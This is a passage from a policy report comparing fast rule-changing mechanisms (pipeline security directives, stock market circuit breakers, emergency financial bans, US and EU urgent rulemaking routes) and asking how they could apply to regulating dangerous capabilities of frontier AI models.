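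In July 2022 TSA rewrote the second directive to specify outcomes and let operators choose how to achieve them. For example, an operator must separate its networks well enough that an intruder in the office system cannot disrupt the pipeline. The operator sets out its methods in a plan that TSA must approve. The 2023 version kept this approach and added more detail on testing and reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Updates Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2023). By then TSA was also taking advice from the industry, according to a TSA press release (2023).

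TSA has renewed the directives repeatedly. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* records the board's approval of the 2024 renewals, and another version of the second directive took effect in May 2025. TSA proposed a permanent rule for public comment in November 2024 but was still using the second series of directives in January 2026 (TSA, 2026). The expiry dates gave TSA a regular occasion to improve a bad text, but they did not produce a permanent rule, probably because another renewal was always easier. Pipeline operators have spent more than four years under directives that TSA first adopted as emergency measures.

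### A list of tests for AI models

An AI law could copy the catalogue's design by requiring every developer of a frontier model to run the tests on an official list, before release and on models already in use, and to adopt any listed safeguard by a deadline. After the discovery about Alder's model, the regulator would add a test for attacks on industrial equipment and require identity checks for such work. These additions would bind Birch and any company founded later, just as an amendment would, but the law's text would not change. The list could also cover a danger that the law's drafters did not foresee, which an automatic halt cannot do.

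The entry could name a test without naming the model that failed it. Attackers would learn that some model has this ability, but not which one.

Remedies would be harder to find for AI than for software. CISA lists a flaw only when a remedy exists, so agencies mostly install a patch the manufacturer has already written. A newly discovered AI ability may have no reliable test, and developers may need months to build a safeguard. It would make sense for the regulator to list a test only after a second team has repeated the finding, and a safeguard only after someone has shown that it works. Until then, it would still need temporary orders. But it should not copy the catalogue's requirement for evidence of exploitation, because the first attack on a water plant could leave a city without water.

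The pipeline directives suggest that an entry should state the result a developer must achieve. Alder might be able to block dangerous requests without checking everyone's identity, and Birch might need a different method. But officials would have to judge each company's method, which takes longer than confirming that it has installed a patch. They would also need to remove outdated tests or lower their priority, as CISA now does with minor flaws. Otherwise, the list would take up more and more of developers' time.

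The biggest difference from frontier AI rules is that most US cyber directives bind government agencies. An agency that objects to a deadline can appeal to the White House but is very unlikely to sue CISA. A private developer could sue, arguing that an official who adds a costly test is making a new rule without consultation. Congress expressly let TSA skip consultation, which partly answers that argument. An AI regulator would need similar authority, with limits on what it could add to the list.

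Contracts could solve part of this problem. BOD 26-04 does not bind cloud companies, but FedRAMP (2026) responded to it by making matching security rules mandatory from 7 December for the providers it covers. The government could likewise require any developer that sells it AI services to run the listed tests. This requirement would not apply to a developer with no government customers, and a company that found the tests too expensive could avoid them by giving up its government business.

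## Financial markets: automatic trading halts and temporary bans

US stock exchanges use automatic halts, which can stop trading in every share in the country within seconds. Regulators can also choose to ban a type of trading for weeks or months.

### How a market-wide halt works

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies' share prices, falls too far in one day. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a panel of exchanges and trading firms, sets out the steps. Each morning a central data processor calculates the index levels that would be 7%, 13% and 20% below the previous day's close. If the index closed at 6,000, the levels would be 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. From 9:30 a.m. the processor receives a new index value every second and compares it with these levels.

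A 7% fall stops trading for 15 minutes. Each exchange then holds an auction of the shares listed on it to find a price for trading to resume. A 13% fall brings another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The first two levels apply only before 3:25 p.m., and each can halt trading only once a day.

Part of the process is still manual. The Chicago exchange that trades futures on the index (contracts to buy or sell at a later date) stops trading when its staff hear about the halt on a conference call. In March 2020, this took them about a minute each time.

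### Price bands for single stocks

The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes separate limits for individual stocks. The processor averages a stock's price over the previous five minutes and sets a band around the average. The band is 5% either way for most large companies and 10% for smaller ones. If a large company's shares have averaged $25, nobody may trade them below $23.75 or above $26.25. The band moves with the average, so a stock that falls gradually can lose a lot of value in a day without a trading pause.

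Suppose the lowest price any seller is asking drops to $23.75, the lower edge of the stock's price band. Unless buyers accept the offers at that price or sellers withdraw them within 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. Prices reached the edge of a band in this way 97,195 times in 2025, but only 10,763 pauses followed. The 15-second wait therefore avoided a pause in about eight of nine cases.

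Neither kind of halt amends a rule. The threshold is still 7% afterwards, and traders have no new duties. To change the threshold, the exchanges must propose new rule text to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets.

### How the exchanges revised the rules

The exchanges have changed the market-wide thresholds several times since they introduced them:

| Year | Falls that halt trading | Reason for the change |
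|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 or 400 points in the Dow Jones index | The Dow fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987 |
| 1997 | 350 or 550 points in the Dow | Share prices had risen, so the old triggers were too sensitive |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% or 30% in the Dow | The October 1997 halts seemed unnecessary |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% or 20% in the S&P 500 | The old levels did not stop the "flash crash" of May 2010 |

The first trading halts were triggered by a fixed fall in points, which was a mistake. A fall of 250 points was 12% of the Dow in 1988 but only 4.1% by late 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. The exchanges raised the trigger to 350 points, but on 27 October 1997 a fall of 4.54% still halted the market. Prices kept dropping after it reopened, and a second halt closed it for the day. SEC staff noted that the Dow had fallen by at least 4.54% on 11 earlier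 days since 1945, and they found little evidence that the market had been short of buyers. Percentage triggers solved this problem because they adjust as the index rises. The cost threshold in California's SB 1047 would have had the same flaw as the point triggers.

The percentage thresholds set in 1998 turned out to be too high. On 6 May 2010 the Dow dropped about 9% in 13 minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The drop never reached the 10% needed for a first-level halt, which the rules did not allow after 2:30 p.m. anyway. Five weeks later the SEC approved a simpler pause for individual stocks, and in September it extended the pause to more of them, according to *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers*. It approved the current price bands and market-wide thresholds in May 2012. Adopting a stopgap within weeks and taking longer over its replacement seems a good approach for AI rules too.

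Temporary rules also lasted a long time in financial markets. The SEC approved the 2012 changes as pilots. It made the price bands permanent in 2019, but the thresholds for market-wide trading halts were still a pilot in March 2021, when the Working Group recommended keeping them.

Exchanges can also change a rule during a crisis. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2020) records that the New York Stock Exchange changed its procedure for reopening after a 20% fall. The notice came out on 17 March 2020, between the third and fourth halts of that month. Exchanges could act quickly because they had already realised, while preparing for a drill in June 2019, that they planned to reopen in different ways.

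A less urgent change took longer in 2026. Some exchanges were preparing to trade overnight, when there are fewer buyers and prices can jump. They proposed overnight price bands on 27 May. The SEC received no comments and approved the bands on 5 August, with a planned start on 6 December. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) calls the bands a first step. The exchanges will collect data on overnight trading and then propose a replacement.

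### The four halts of March 2020

The market-wide breaker had halted trading on only one day before 2020. It halted trading again on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as investors took in the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 16 March the index fell past the 7% threshold one second after the market opened, before most of its stocks had traded. More than 28% of stocks on the two main exchanges also had at least one single-stock pause that month, compared with 1.4% in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

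The Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. Every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and second-to-second price swings soon subsided. But the group included the exchanges that run the system, and prices might have settled without a halt.

Other researchers disagree about how much the halts helped. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but investors bought more of the worst-hit stocks. It concludes that the halts helped stabilise the market. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, found "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold. Chen suggests that the market would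 probably have been fine without the halts.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after its main index of large companies lost 45% in three months the previous summer. A 5% move in either direction would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m., and trading halted for 15 minutes. By 1:33 p.m. it had fallen 7%, which closed the market. On 7 January the first halt came at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the system that evening. Its spokesman said that the circuit breaker was not the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Analysts thought the 5% and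 7% thresholds were too low and too close together. Americans had criticized their own circuit breaker for the same reason in 1997.

The regulator had consulted the public for two weeks in September 2015 and announced the final rule a month before it took effect, but the consultation did not prevent the mistake. The regulator's ability to withdraw the rule within hours limited the damage.

### The magnet effect

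Critics blamed China's circuit breaker for a magnet effect, in which a breaker can cause the panic it is meant to interrupt. When prices approach the threshold, traders who fear being unable to sell during a halt rush to sell first, which pushes prices down further and triggers the halt.

The Chinese data give this theory some support. In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues examined trading in index futures minute by minute. They found sudden price jumps in 13 of 2,700 minutes (0.48%) in the ten trading days before the breaker began, and in 10 of 624 minutes (1.60%) while it was in force. Jumps also became more likely as the index neared the 5% trigger, even after the researchers allowed for volatility and for how easily traders could buy and sell. They found no such pattern in an earlier period when the index fell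 just as far but there was no breaker.

However, the futures were no more likely to fall in any given minute as the trigger approached, and ordinary volatility did not rise. The result depends on ten jumps in four unusual days, too few to settle the question. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) also studied the two days of halts and found that the halts did not stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

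Stronger evidence comes from the United States. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models investors who know that a halt would leave them unable to sell. In the model, holding shares becomes riskier as the market nears the trigger, so prices must fall further to attract buyers. The paper then checks the model against futures trading from 2013 to 2020. As the index approached a trigger, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading volume rose, and large falls became more likely than large gains.

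The Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. After the four halts of March 2020, the index fell to lows between 8.01% and 12.18% below the previous close, short of the 13% trigger. This is reasonable evidence that the second trigger did not pull prices towards it. It is much weaker evidence about the first trigger, where the question is how traders behaved before the halt. The group also noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, but that is a single day.

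Chen thinks regulators should base thresholds on how much prices normally move, and look for direct evidence that trading has broken down. South Korea may need to reconsider its thresholds. Its circuit breaker halts trading for 20 minutes if an index stays more than 8% down for over a minute, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The exchange used it for the tenth time that year on 6 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). A trigger that goes off almost monthly may be responding to ordinary volatility, though 2026 may have been an exceptionally bad year.

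### The SEC's emergency orders

For dangers that no automatic halt covers, section 12(k)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC impose, change or suspend requirements in an emergency, such as sudden and excessive swings in share prices. An order can last up to 10 business days, and the SEC may extend it if the emergency continues, to a maximum of 30 calendar days in total.

The SEC used this power repeatedly after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. On 17 September it tightened its rules on short selling, in which an investor sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back more cheaply. The change took effect immediately, and the SEC then took comments for 30 days. The next day it banned short sales of financial companies' shares, starting just after midnight. It amended the ban on 21 September and extended it on 2 October through its *Order Extending Emergency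 Order* (2008). The ban ended on 8 October, shortly after Congress passed a rescue plan for the banks.

The SEC called these measures orders, but the ban applied to anyone who wanted to sell those shares short, so it was in substance an emergency amendment with an expiry date.

The ban probably did more harm than good. The economists Ekkehart Boehmer, Charles Jones and Xiaoyan Zhang found in 2013 that it reduced short selling of the largest affected stocks by about 77%, but made the affected stocks costlier to trade and their prices more volatile. The same year, Alessandro Beber and Marco Pagano compared bans in 30 countries and found that they made trading harder, slowed the effect of news on prices and did not hold prices up, except possibly for US financial stocks. Even that exception is doubtful, because the US government announced its bank rescue at almost the same time as the ban. The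 30-day limit on the ban reduced any harm it did.

### Temporary bans in the European Union

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has had a similar power since 2012, under Article 28 of the EU's short-selling regulation. It can restrict or ban short selling across the Union if a cross-border threat to markets or financial stability arises and national regulators have not acted or have not dealt with the threat adequately. ESMA must first consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the whole financial system, and consider whether the measure would make trading harder or create uncertainty out of proportion to its benefits. A measure lapses after three months unless ESMA renews it.

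In March 2020 ESMA used the power to lower the threshold at which investors had to report short positions from 0.2% of a company's shares to 0.1%. It renewed the measure three times and let it lapse after a year. The Commission made the lower threshold permanent from January 2022 through a delegated act, a measure that changes non-essential parts of a law.

ESMA has a separate power over financial products, which it used in July 2018 to ban the sale of binary options to ordinary investors. Binary options are essentially bets on whether a price will rise or fall. ESMA renewed the ban three times and ended it after most national regulators had adopted permanent bans. In both cases a permanent rule eventually followed, but none has followed the American pipeline directives.

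The United Kingdom, then a member state, asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul Article 28, arguing that the law gave ESMA too much political discretion. Since the 1958 case *Meroni*, the court has limited the powers that EU institutions may hand to other bodies. *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU?* (European Law Blog, 2014) quotes the concern that agencies could become "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power".

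The court's adviser, the Advocate General, sided with Britain on a different ground. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-270/12* (2013) argues that the regulation's legal basis was the harmonisation of national laws, and that these emergency powers went beyond it.

The judges disagreed with both. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12* (2014) upheld the power because the law set precise conditions for its use and courts could review whether ESMA had met them. The judges also noted that the treaties expressly allow EU agencies to adopt general measures and that this field needs technical expertise. On the legal basis, they held that a last-resort power covering the whole Union did help to harmonise national rules. The conditions that make the power slower to use are thus a large part of why it is lawful. A European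 agency with emergency powers over AI would probably need similar conditions.

### Why AI has no equivalent of the S&P 500

Circuit breakers work because everyone accepts the same measure of the market. The Working Group preferred the S&P 500 partly because it covers many companies and its method is public. The index's provider calculates it in three separate data centres and checks that the results agree. The group rejected funds and futures that track the index, because a few large orders can distort their prices. For example, in December 2020 a burst of orders moved the price of one such fund from about $365 to $378 and back in less than a second.

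Nobody publishes a comparable figure for the danger of AI models. A capability test produces a score only when someone runs it, usually on one version of one model, and the developer often decides when. Scores from different tests do not combine into a single index. Proposals to give AI developers bank-style safety buffers face much the same difficulty, because someone would first have to measure the risk. In the Alder case, the university team would have a description of an attack on a water plant but could not point to a change in any agreed measure of risk.

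Restarting an AI model is also harder than restarting trading. A fifteen-minute halt gives traders time to read the news and place new orders, so the market has changed by the time it reopens. Alder's model would be just as dangerous after a pause, so a halt would need a condition for ending it, such as proof that a safeguard works.

AI developers might also produce a magnet effect. If a model had to go offline once it reached a certain test score, a developer whose model was nearing that score could delay further testing or rush a release. The regulator could reduce this temptation by running the tests itself at times the developer doesn't choose.

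## Legal routes for changing a rule without the usual consultation

The SEC and ESMA can act quickly because legislators gave them emergency powers over financial markets. An agency without such a power may still be able to postpone consultation under the general law on rulemaking. The table compares the main routes in the United States and the European Union, including two that Congress created for particular dangers.

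| Route | Legal test | Earliest effect | Maximum life | Route to permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US good cause exception | Consultation is "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" | On publication | None | Usually comments afterwards, then a final rule |
| US emergency workplace standard | Workers face grave danger, and the standard is necessary to protect them | On publication | Until replaced; a permanent standard is due within six months | The emergency text doubles as the proposal |
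| US temporary drug scheduling | Necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety | 30 days after a public notice | Two years, plus one | Ordinary scheduling, with a scientific evaluation |
| California emergency regulation | Immediate action is needed to avoid serious harm to the public | Usually about two weeks | 180 days, plus two renewals of 90 days | Full consultation before it expires |
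| New York emergency rule | Immediate adoption is necessary for health, safety or general welfare | On filing | 90 days, then renewals of up to 60 days each | Ordinary rulemaking |
| EU urgent delegated act | Urgency, as the parent law defines it | Without delay | None, unless the parent law sets one | Stays in force if Parliament and Council do not object |
| EU urgent implementing act | Duly justified imperative grounds of urgency | Immediately | Six months, unless the parent law differs | A new act through the ordinary committee procedure |

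### Interim final rules

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) governs how US federal agencies make rules. An agency with good cause to skip consultation often issues an interim final rule, which is binding from publication, and invites comments afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025), the agency typically promises to answer significant comments and publish a replacement. But the APA sets no deadline for doing so, and many interim rules are never replaced.

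A direct final rule is a less drastic option for changes that nobody is likely to oppose. It takes effect after a comment period unless someone objects. If someone does, the agency normally withdraws the rule and starts again with an ordinary proposal. This route would suit a technical correction to a test's name better than a costly new safeguard.

Good cause can also remove the usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect and the 60-day wait for major rules. Economically significant rules separately require White House review. This review typically adds several months, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, though the reviewing office can waive it.

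### How courts test urgency

If Congress had given a federal agency the power to set safety standards for frontier models, and the agency wanted every developer to adopt Alder's identity check within a week, it would have to show that waiting for consultation was impracticable or against the public interest. It could not call consultation "unnecessary", because courts reserve that word for minor changes in which the public has little interest.

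Courts read the exception narrowly and look for evidence of a specific harm that delay would cause. The Federal Aviation Administration had good cause to skip consultation on new helicopter safety rules in Hawaii after seven fatal accidents in nine months. But judges have rejected claims that rested on speculation, and an agency cannot rely on the general safety purpose of the law it enforces. The AI agency would therefore need to put the university team's findings on the record, preferably with evidence that a second team had reproduced them. It would also have to describe the danger without giving attackers instructions.

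An agency that waits too long weakens its claim that a rule is too urgent for consultation. The Congressional Research Service cites rulings in which delays of six to eight months undermined the claim of urgency, and another in which an agency had waited two years to issue its emergency rules. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), however, the Supreme Court accepted the two months the health department spent preparing a COVID-19 vaccination rule for health workers. An AI agency may need months to confirm an ambiguous signal, and a developer that sues will probably count the delay from the day the signal arrived. The agency could protect itself by recording when it received each piece of evidence and what it did next.

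Announcing a rule in advance can itself cause harm. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, a federal court accepted that advance notice of a price increase could lead producers to hold back oil until the increase took effect. In 1992 another court rejected a similar argument from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which feared that developers would hurry to build damaging projects before stricter permit rules applied. The court noted that prices can change rapidly but construction requires long planning, and it found no evidence that developers would or could rush. A finished AI model can go on sale in a day, so the oil case seems the closer comparison. An agency regulating AI would still need evidence that an AI developer might rush, such as a planned release date.

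The same test applies when an agency wants to loosen a rule. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the Environmental Protection Agency had skipped consultation to give one manufacturer quicker relief from the cost of compliance. The court held that this was not good cause, since almost any new regulation causes someone economic hardship. For the same reason, an agency probably could not skip consultation merely because a developer found the identity check expensive. It would have a much better argument if the check had locked out engineers and prevented them from repairing water plants.

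If a court finds that an agency had no good cause, it usually cancels the rule. But the agency can often avoid this by taking comments after publication and issuing a final rule before the case is decided. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld final rules that had begun as interim ones, treating any fault in the procedure as harmless. This approach keeps useful rules from being cancelled over procedural errors, but it also gives agencies less reason to consult while they are still choosing between options.

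### *NFIB v. OSHA*

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has its own fast route under section 655(c) of title 29 of the U.S. Code. The Secretary of Labor must issue an emergency standard without consultation if workers face grave danger from harmful substances or new hazards and the standard is necessary to protect them.

These standards have done badly in court. OSHA issued nine before the COVID-19 pandemic. Opponents challenged six, and only one survived in full. In 1984 a federal appeals court blocked an emergency limit on asbestos, although OSHA estimated that six months of exposure at the old limit would eventually kill at least 80 workers. The judges thought the estimate was too uncertain and believed OSHA could have achieved much of the benefit by enforcing its existing rules.

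On 5 November 2021, OSHA issued an emergency COVID-19 standard requiring employers with at least 100 staff to ensure that workers were either vaccinated or tested weekly and masked. The standard covered about 84 million people, and OSHA expected it to save more than 6,500 lives in six months.

The Supreme Court blocked OSHA's COVID-19 emergency standard in January 2022, by six votes to three, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*. The majority held that OSHA had probably exceeded its authority, because Congress had empowered the agency to regulate workplace hazards and people could also catch COVID-19 at home, at school or at a sports event. The majority did not dispute that the pandemic was dangerous, and it accepted that OSHA could regulate special risks, such as those facing researchers who work with the virus. OSHA withdrew the standard within two weeks.

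In *Biden v. Missouri*, decided on the same day as the OSHA case, the Court allowed the health department's vaccination rule by five votes to four. The department had published its rule on the same day as OSHA's and in response to the same virus, so the different outcomes were mainly due to what Congress had authorised. The statute let the health secretary set conditions that he considered necessary for patients' health and safety in facilities that take federal money, and the majority thought a vaccination requirement fitted that power well.

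By the same reasoning, OSHA probably could not require Alder to check its customers' identities on the ground that an attack might injure workers at a water plant. The attack would endanger the whole town, and no emergency procedure can extend OSHA's authority over workplaces to AI models.

### Major questions and *Loper Bright*

The majority in the OSHA case also expected Congress to speak clearly when giving an agency power over matters of vast economic and political significance. Five months later, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Court called this the major questions doctrine and used it to reject a plan for moving electricity generation away from coal.

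Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, are certain that the doctrine would apply to a system of government approval for AI models. They found no agency with clear authority to restrict the release of frontier models in general. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write standards but cannot enforce them. The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used to justify reporting duties for AI developers, is meant to secure supplies for national defence and would be a risky basis for restricting a model's release. They think Congress would not have to list each permitted measure, but the statute would have to make clear that the agency has the power to take such measures.

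*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) makes unclear statutes even riskier. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law, but now they decide the best meaning themselves. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one with up to three horsepower, and manufacturers argued that anything above one horsepower was not small. A court found the law ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today a court would choose the better of the two readings, unless it found that Congress had left the definition to the department.

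An agency would face the same risk if it stretched an old definition of "frontier model" to cover a new kind of system. The decision matters less where Congress has expressly told an agency to define a term. It also affects disputes about urgency, where judges will probably decide for themselves what "good cause" means but defer more to the agency's factual findings.

### Temporary drug scheduling

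Congress can give an agency clear authority in advance, as it did in section 811(h) of title 21. The Attorney General, acting in practice through the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), may place a new drug in the most restricted legal category to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The DEA must publish its intention and notify the health secretary 30 days beforehand. It must also consider the drug's history of abuse, how widespread the abuse is, and the risk to public health. It can leave the full scientific and medical evaluation until the permanent decision.

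The statute bars judicial review of a temporary order. The Supreme Court upheld the power in *Touby v. United States* (1991), noting that a person facing prosecution could still challenge the order as part of their defence. This safeguard is unsatisfactory because someone must risk prison to use it, and it would work no better for an AI developer.

The DEA used the power repeatedly against variants of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, but chemists could alter the molecule slightly and sell something the orders did not cover. In February 2018 the DEA therefore restricted the entire class of fentanyl-related substances, including variants that nobody had made yet. This is similar to moving from an order that Alder add an identity check to a rule requiring one for every model with the same ability. The temporary order was due to expire in 2020. Congress extended the restriction several times and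 did not make it permanent until July 2025. Some scientists objected that the class was too broad and would include harmless or even useful compounds. Any AI rule that defines a class by a shared feature risks the same problem.

### The November 2026 chip rule

The Commerce Department's latest rule on AI chips shows how fast an agency can move when Congress has removed the usual procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the rule on the grounds that companies based in China and other restricted countries could rent computing power from data centres elsewhere, and so train advanced AI models on American chips they may not buy. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to a data centre if they know it will supply these companies with large amounts of computing power. The rule also requires licences for shipments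 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies.

The department filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November. It took effect three days later, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence. Their deadline falls about four weeks after the comment period ends, which gives the department a little time to correct mistakes before existing customers lose access. The law firm expects questions about how to add up computing power across linked data centres, a detail that an earlier consultation could have settled.

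This was hardly a sudden emergency, because the department had announced in May 2025 that it would replace the previous administration's chip rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the new rule "long-awaited". A delay of 18 months might well have defeated a claim of good cause.

But the department did not need good cause, because section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from the APA's consultation requirements and judicial review provisions. The main procedural check is that the President must notify two congressional committees in advance and explain any proposed amendment. Bodies other than the responsible agency can also draft the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that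 the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

The exemption makes it as easy to loosen a rule as to tighten one. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions on listed foreign companies to their affiliates, and within six weeks it suspended the change for a year. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 2027, again without consultation. The exemption lets an agency undo an error quickly, but companies struggle to plan around rules that change this fast.

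The November rule also removed a control on exports of certain AI model weights, which the Commerce Department had adopted in January 2025 and never enforced. The department could presumably restore the control within days, but it could not use export law to make Alder check the identity of an American customer who uses the model in the United States.

### Emergency regulations in California and New York

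California reviews an agency's claim of urgency before the emergency rule takes effect. The agency normally gives five working days' notice, then sends the text to the Office of Administrative Law, a separate state body, which has ten days to approve or reject it. Under state law, convenience or speculation alone cannot justify a finding of emergency. If the agency knew about the problem early enough to use the ordinary procedure, it must explain why it did not. A federal agency's claim of urgency might not be reviewed until months later, when someone sues.

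In New York, an emergency rule takes effect as soon as the agency files it with the Department of State. It initially lasts at most 90 days, but the agency may renew it for up to 60 days at a time. Such a rule takes effect faster than one in California and is easier to extend. For most AI dangers, two weeks of outside review seems a reasonable delay, particularly if the agency can order the first company involved to act in the meantime.

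### Urgent measures in the European Union

The EU has two fast routes. The first is a delegated act adopted under an urgency procedure, which is available only if the parent law provides for it. Parliament and the Council ordinarily have about two months to object before a delegated act takes effect. An urgent act applies at once, but the Commission must repeal it if either institution objects. A 2016 agreement between the three institutions reserves the urgency procedure for exceptional cases such as threats to safety or health. Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, so most urgent acts are likely to stay in force.

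The second route uses implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for applying a law. The Commission normally submits a draft to a committee of national representatives before adopting an act. Under Article 8 of Regulation 182/2011, it can adopt an urgent act first but must submit it to the committee within 14 days. If the committee rejects the act under the stricter of the two committee procedures, the Commission must repeal it immediately. In March 2020 the Commission used an urgent implementing act to require authorisation for exports of masks and other protective equipment. The act took effect the day after adoption and lasted six weeks.

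An implementing act can add detail to the parent law but cannot amend it. If the law already required developers to test for dangerous abilities, an implementing act might specify a test for the ability to attack industrial equipment. Changing a threshold in the law itself, such as the AI Act's computation threshold, requires a delegated act or new legislation.

### What legislators must write in advance

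The good cause exception and the two state procedures apply to agencies generally, so a law on AI need not mention them. The agency must still have the power to make the rule, so an emergency procedure does not help a body that can only recommend that a legislature make changes.

The other routes exist only where legislators have written them into a specific law. OSHA cannot use its emergency standards to regulate drugs, and the DEA cannot use its temporary orders to regulate software. Both EU routes need a clause in the parent law, which the Commission cannot add when a crisis begins. Congress would likewise have to pass a provision if it wanted an AI agency to act without proving good cause each time. Congress has sometimes told agencies to issue interim final rules directly, but courts have struggled to decide whether such instructions displace the APA, so the Congressional Research Service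 suggests that Congress state explicitly when they do.

Congress could also set an end date for urgent interim rules. A bill introduced in the 2023–24 Congress would have made them expire after 180 days unless the agency had begun the ordinary procedure. This condition is weak because an agency could publish a proposal and then take no further action, but it would at least require officials to show the public a proposed permanent rule.

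The hardest choice is how much to let the agency change. A power to update a computation threshold is easy to defend in court, but it might not let the agency switch to a different measure when a small model turns out to be dangerous. A power to regulate any serious risk from AI would cover that case, but it would invite a constitutional challenge on the ground that Congress had handed over decisions it must make itself. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for that reason since 1935, though some justices want a stricter test. Congress could reduce the legal risk by naming the kinds of harm the agency may address, such as attacks on water or power supplies, and letting the agency decide which model abilities create them and which safeguards to require.

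## How quickly existing frontier AI laws can be changed

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 contains an emergency procedure for changing its rules. The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's computation threshold, but this usually takes several months. In California, the Legislature has to pass a new statute. Officials can act much faster against a single company, at least in Europe and China.

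### Delegated acts under the AI Act

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those with high-impact capabilities. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the thresholds for this category by delegated act as technology develops, and may add benchmarks and indicators. It could therefore lower the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or add a benchmark that would cover a small model with Alder's ability to attack water plants.

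Article 97 of the EU AI Act governs how long a delegated act takes. The amended text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, requires the Commission to consult experts from every member state before it adopts the act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If either objects, the act does not enter into force. Drafting and consultation take additional time, so five months from start to finish would be quick.

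The delegated act can take effect sooner only if Parliament and the Council both tell the Commission that they will not object. This is the closest thing to a fast route. Neither Article 97, which covers delegated acts, nor the Act's article on implementing acts provides for urgent ones.

In June 2026, two months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, Parliament and the Council amended Article 97 to cover two new powers, one on overlapping product rules and the other on the bodies that certify AI systems. They could have added a clause then, but they kept the three-month period. They were probably thinking about product regulation, not emergencies.

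Delegated acts can change only the provisions that Article 97 lists. These include the computation threshold, the criteria for designating individual models and the documentation that developers must keep. The list omits the Act's outright bans and Article 55, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Adding to the bans or to the Article 55 duties requires new legislation.

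The Commission may not need an amendment to require new tests. Article 55 already requires developers to evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods and to assess systemic risks in general, so the Commission could argue that Alder and Birch must already test for attacks on water plants. A broad duty can cover a danger nobody foresaw, but developers may not know what it requires until the Commission tells them, and they may disagree.

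### The Code of Practice

Most leading developers rely on the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code in about nine months, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter already covers cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI models, can arrange a revision without a vote in Parliament or a fixed waiting period. But signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign the original version.

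Until July 2026 the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, which would have given the code general validity across the Union. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a law amending the AI Act, removed this power on the ground that codes have limited legal effect. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers developers' duties and publishes the result, so an update no longer needs a committee's approval.

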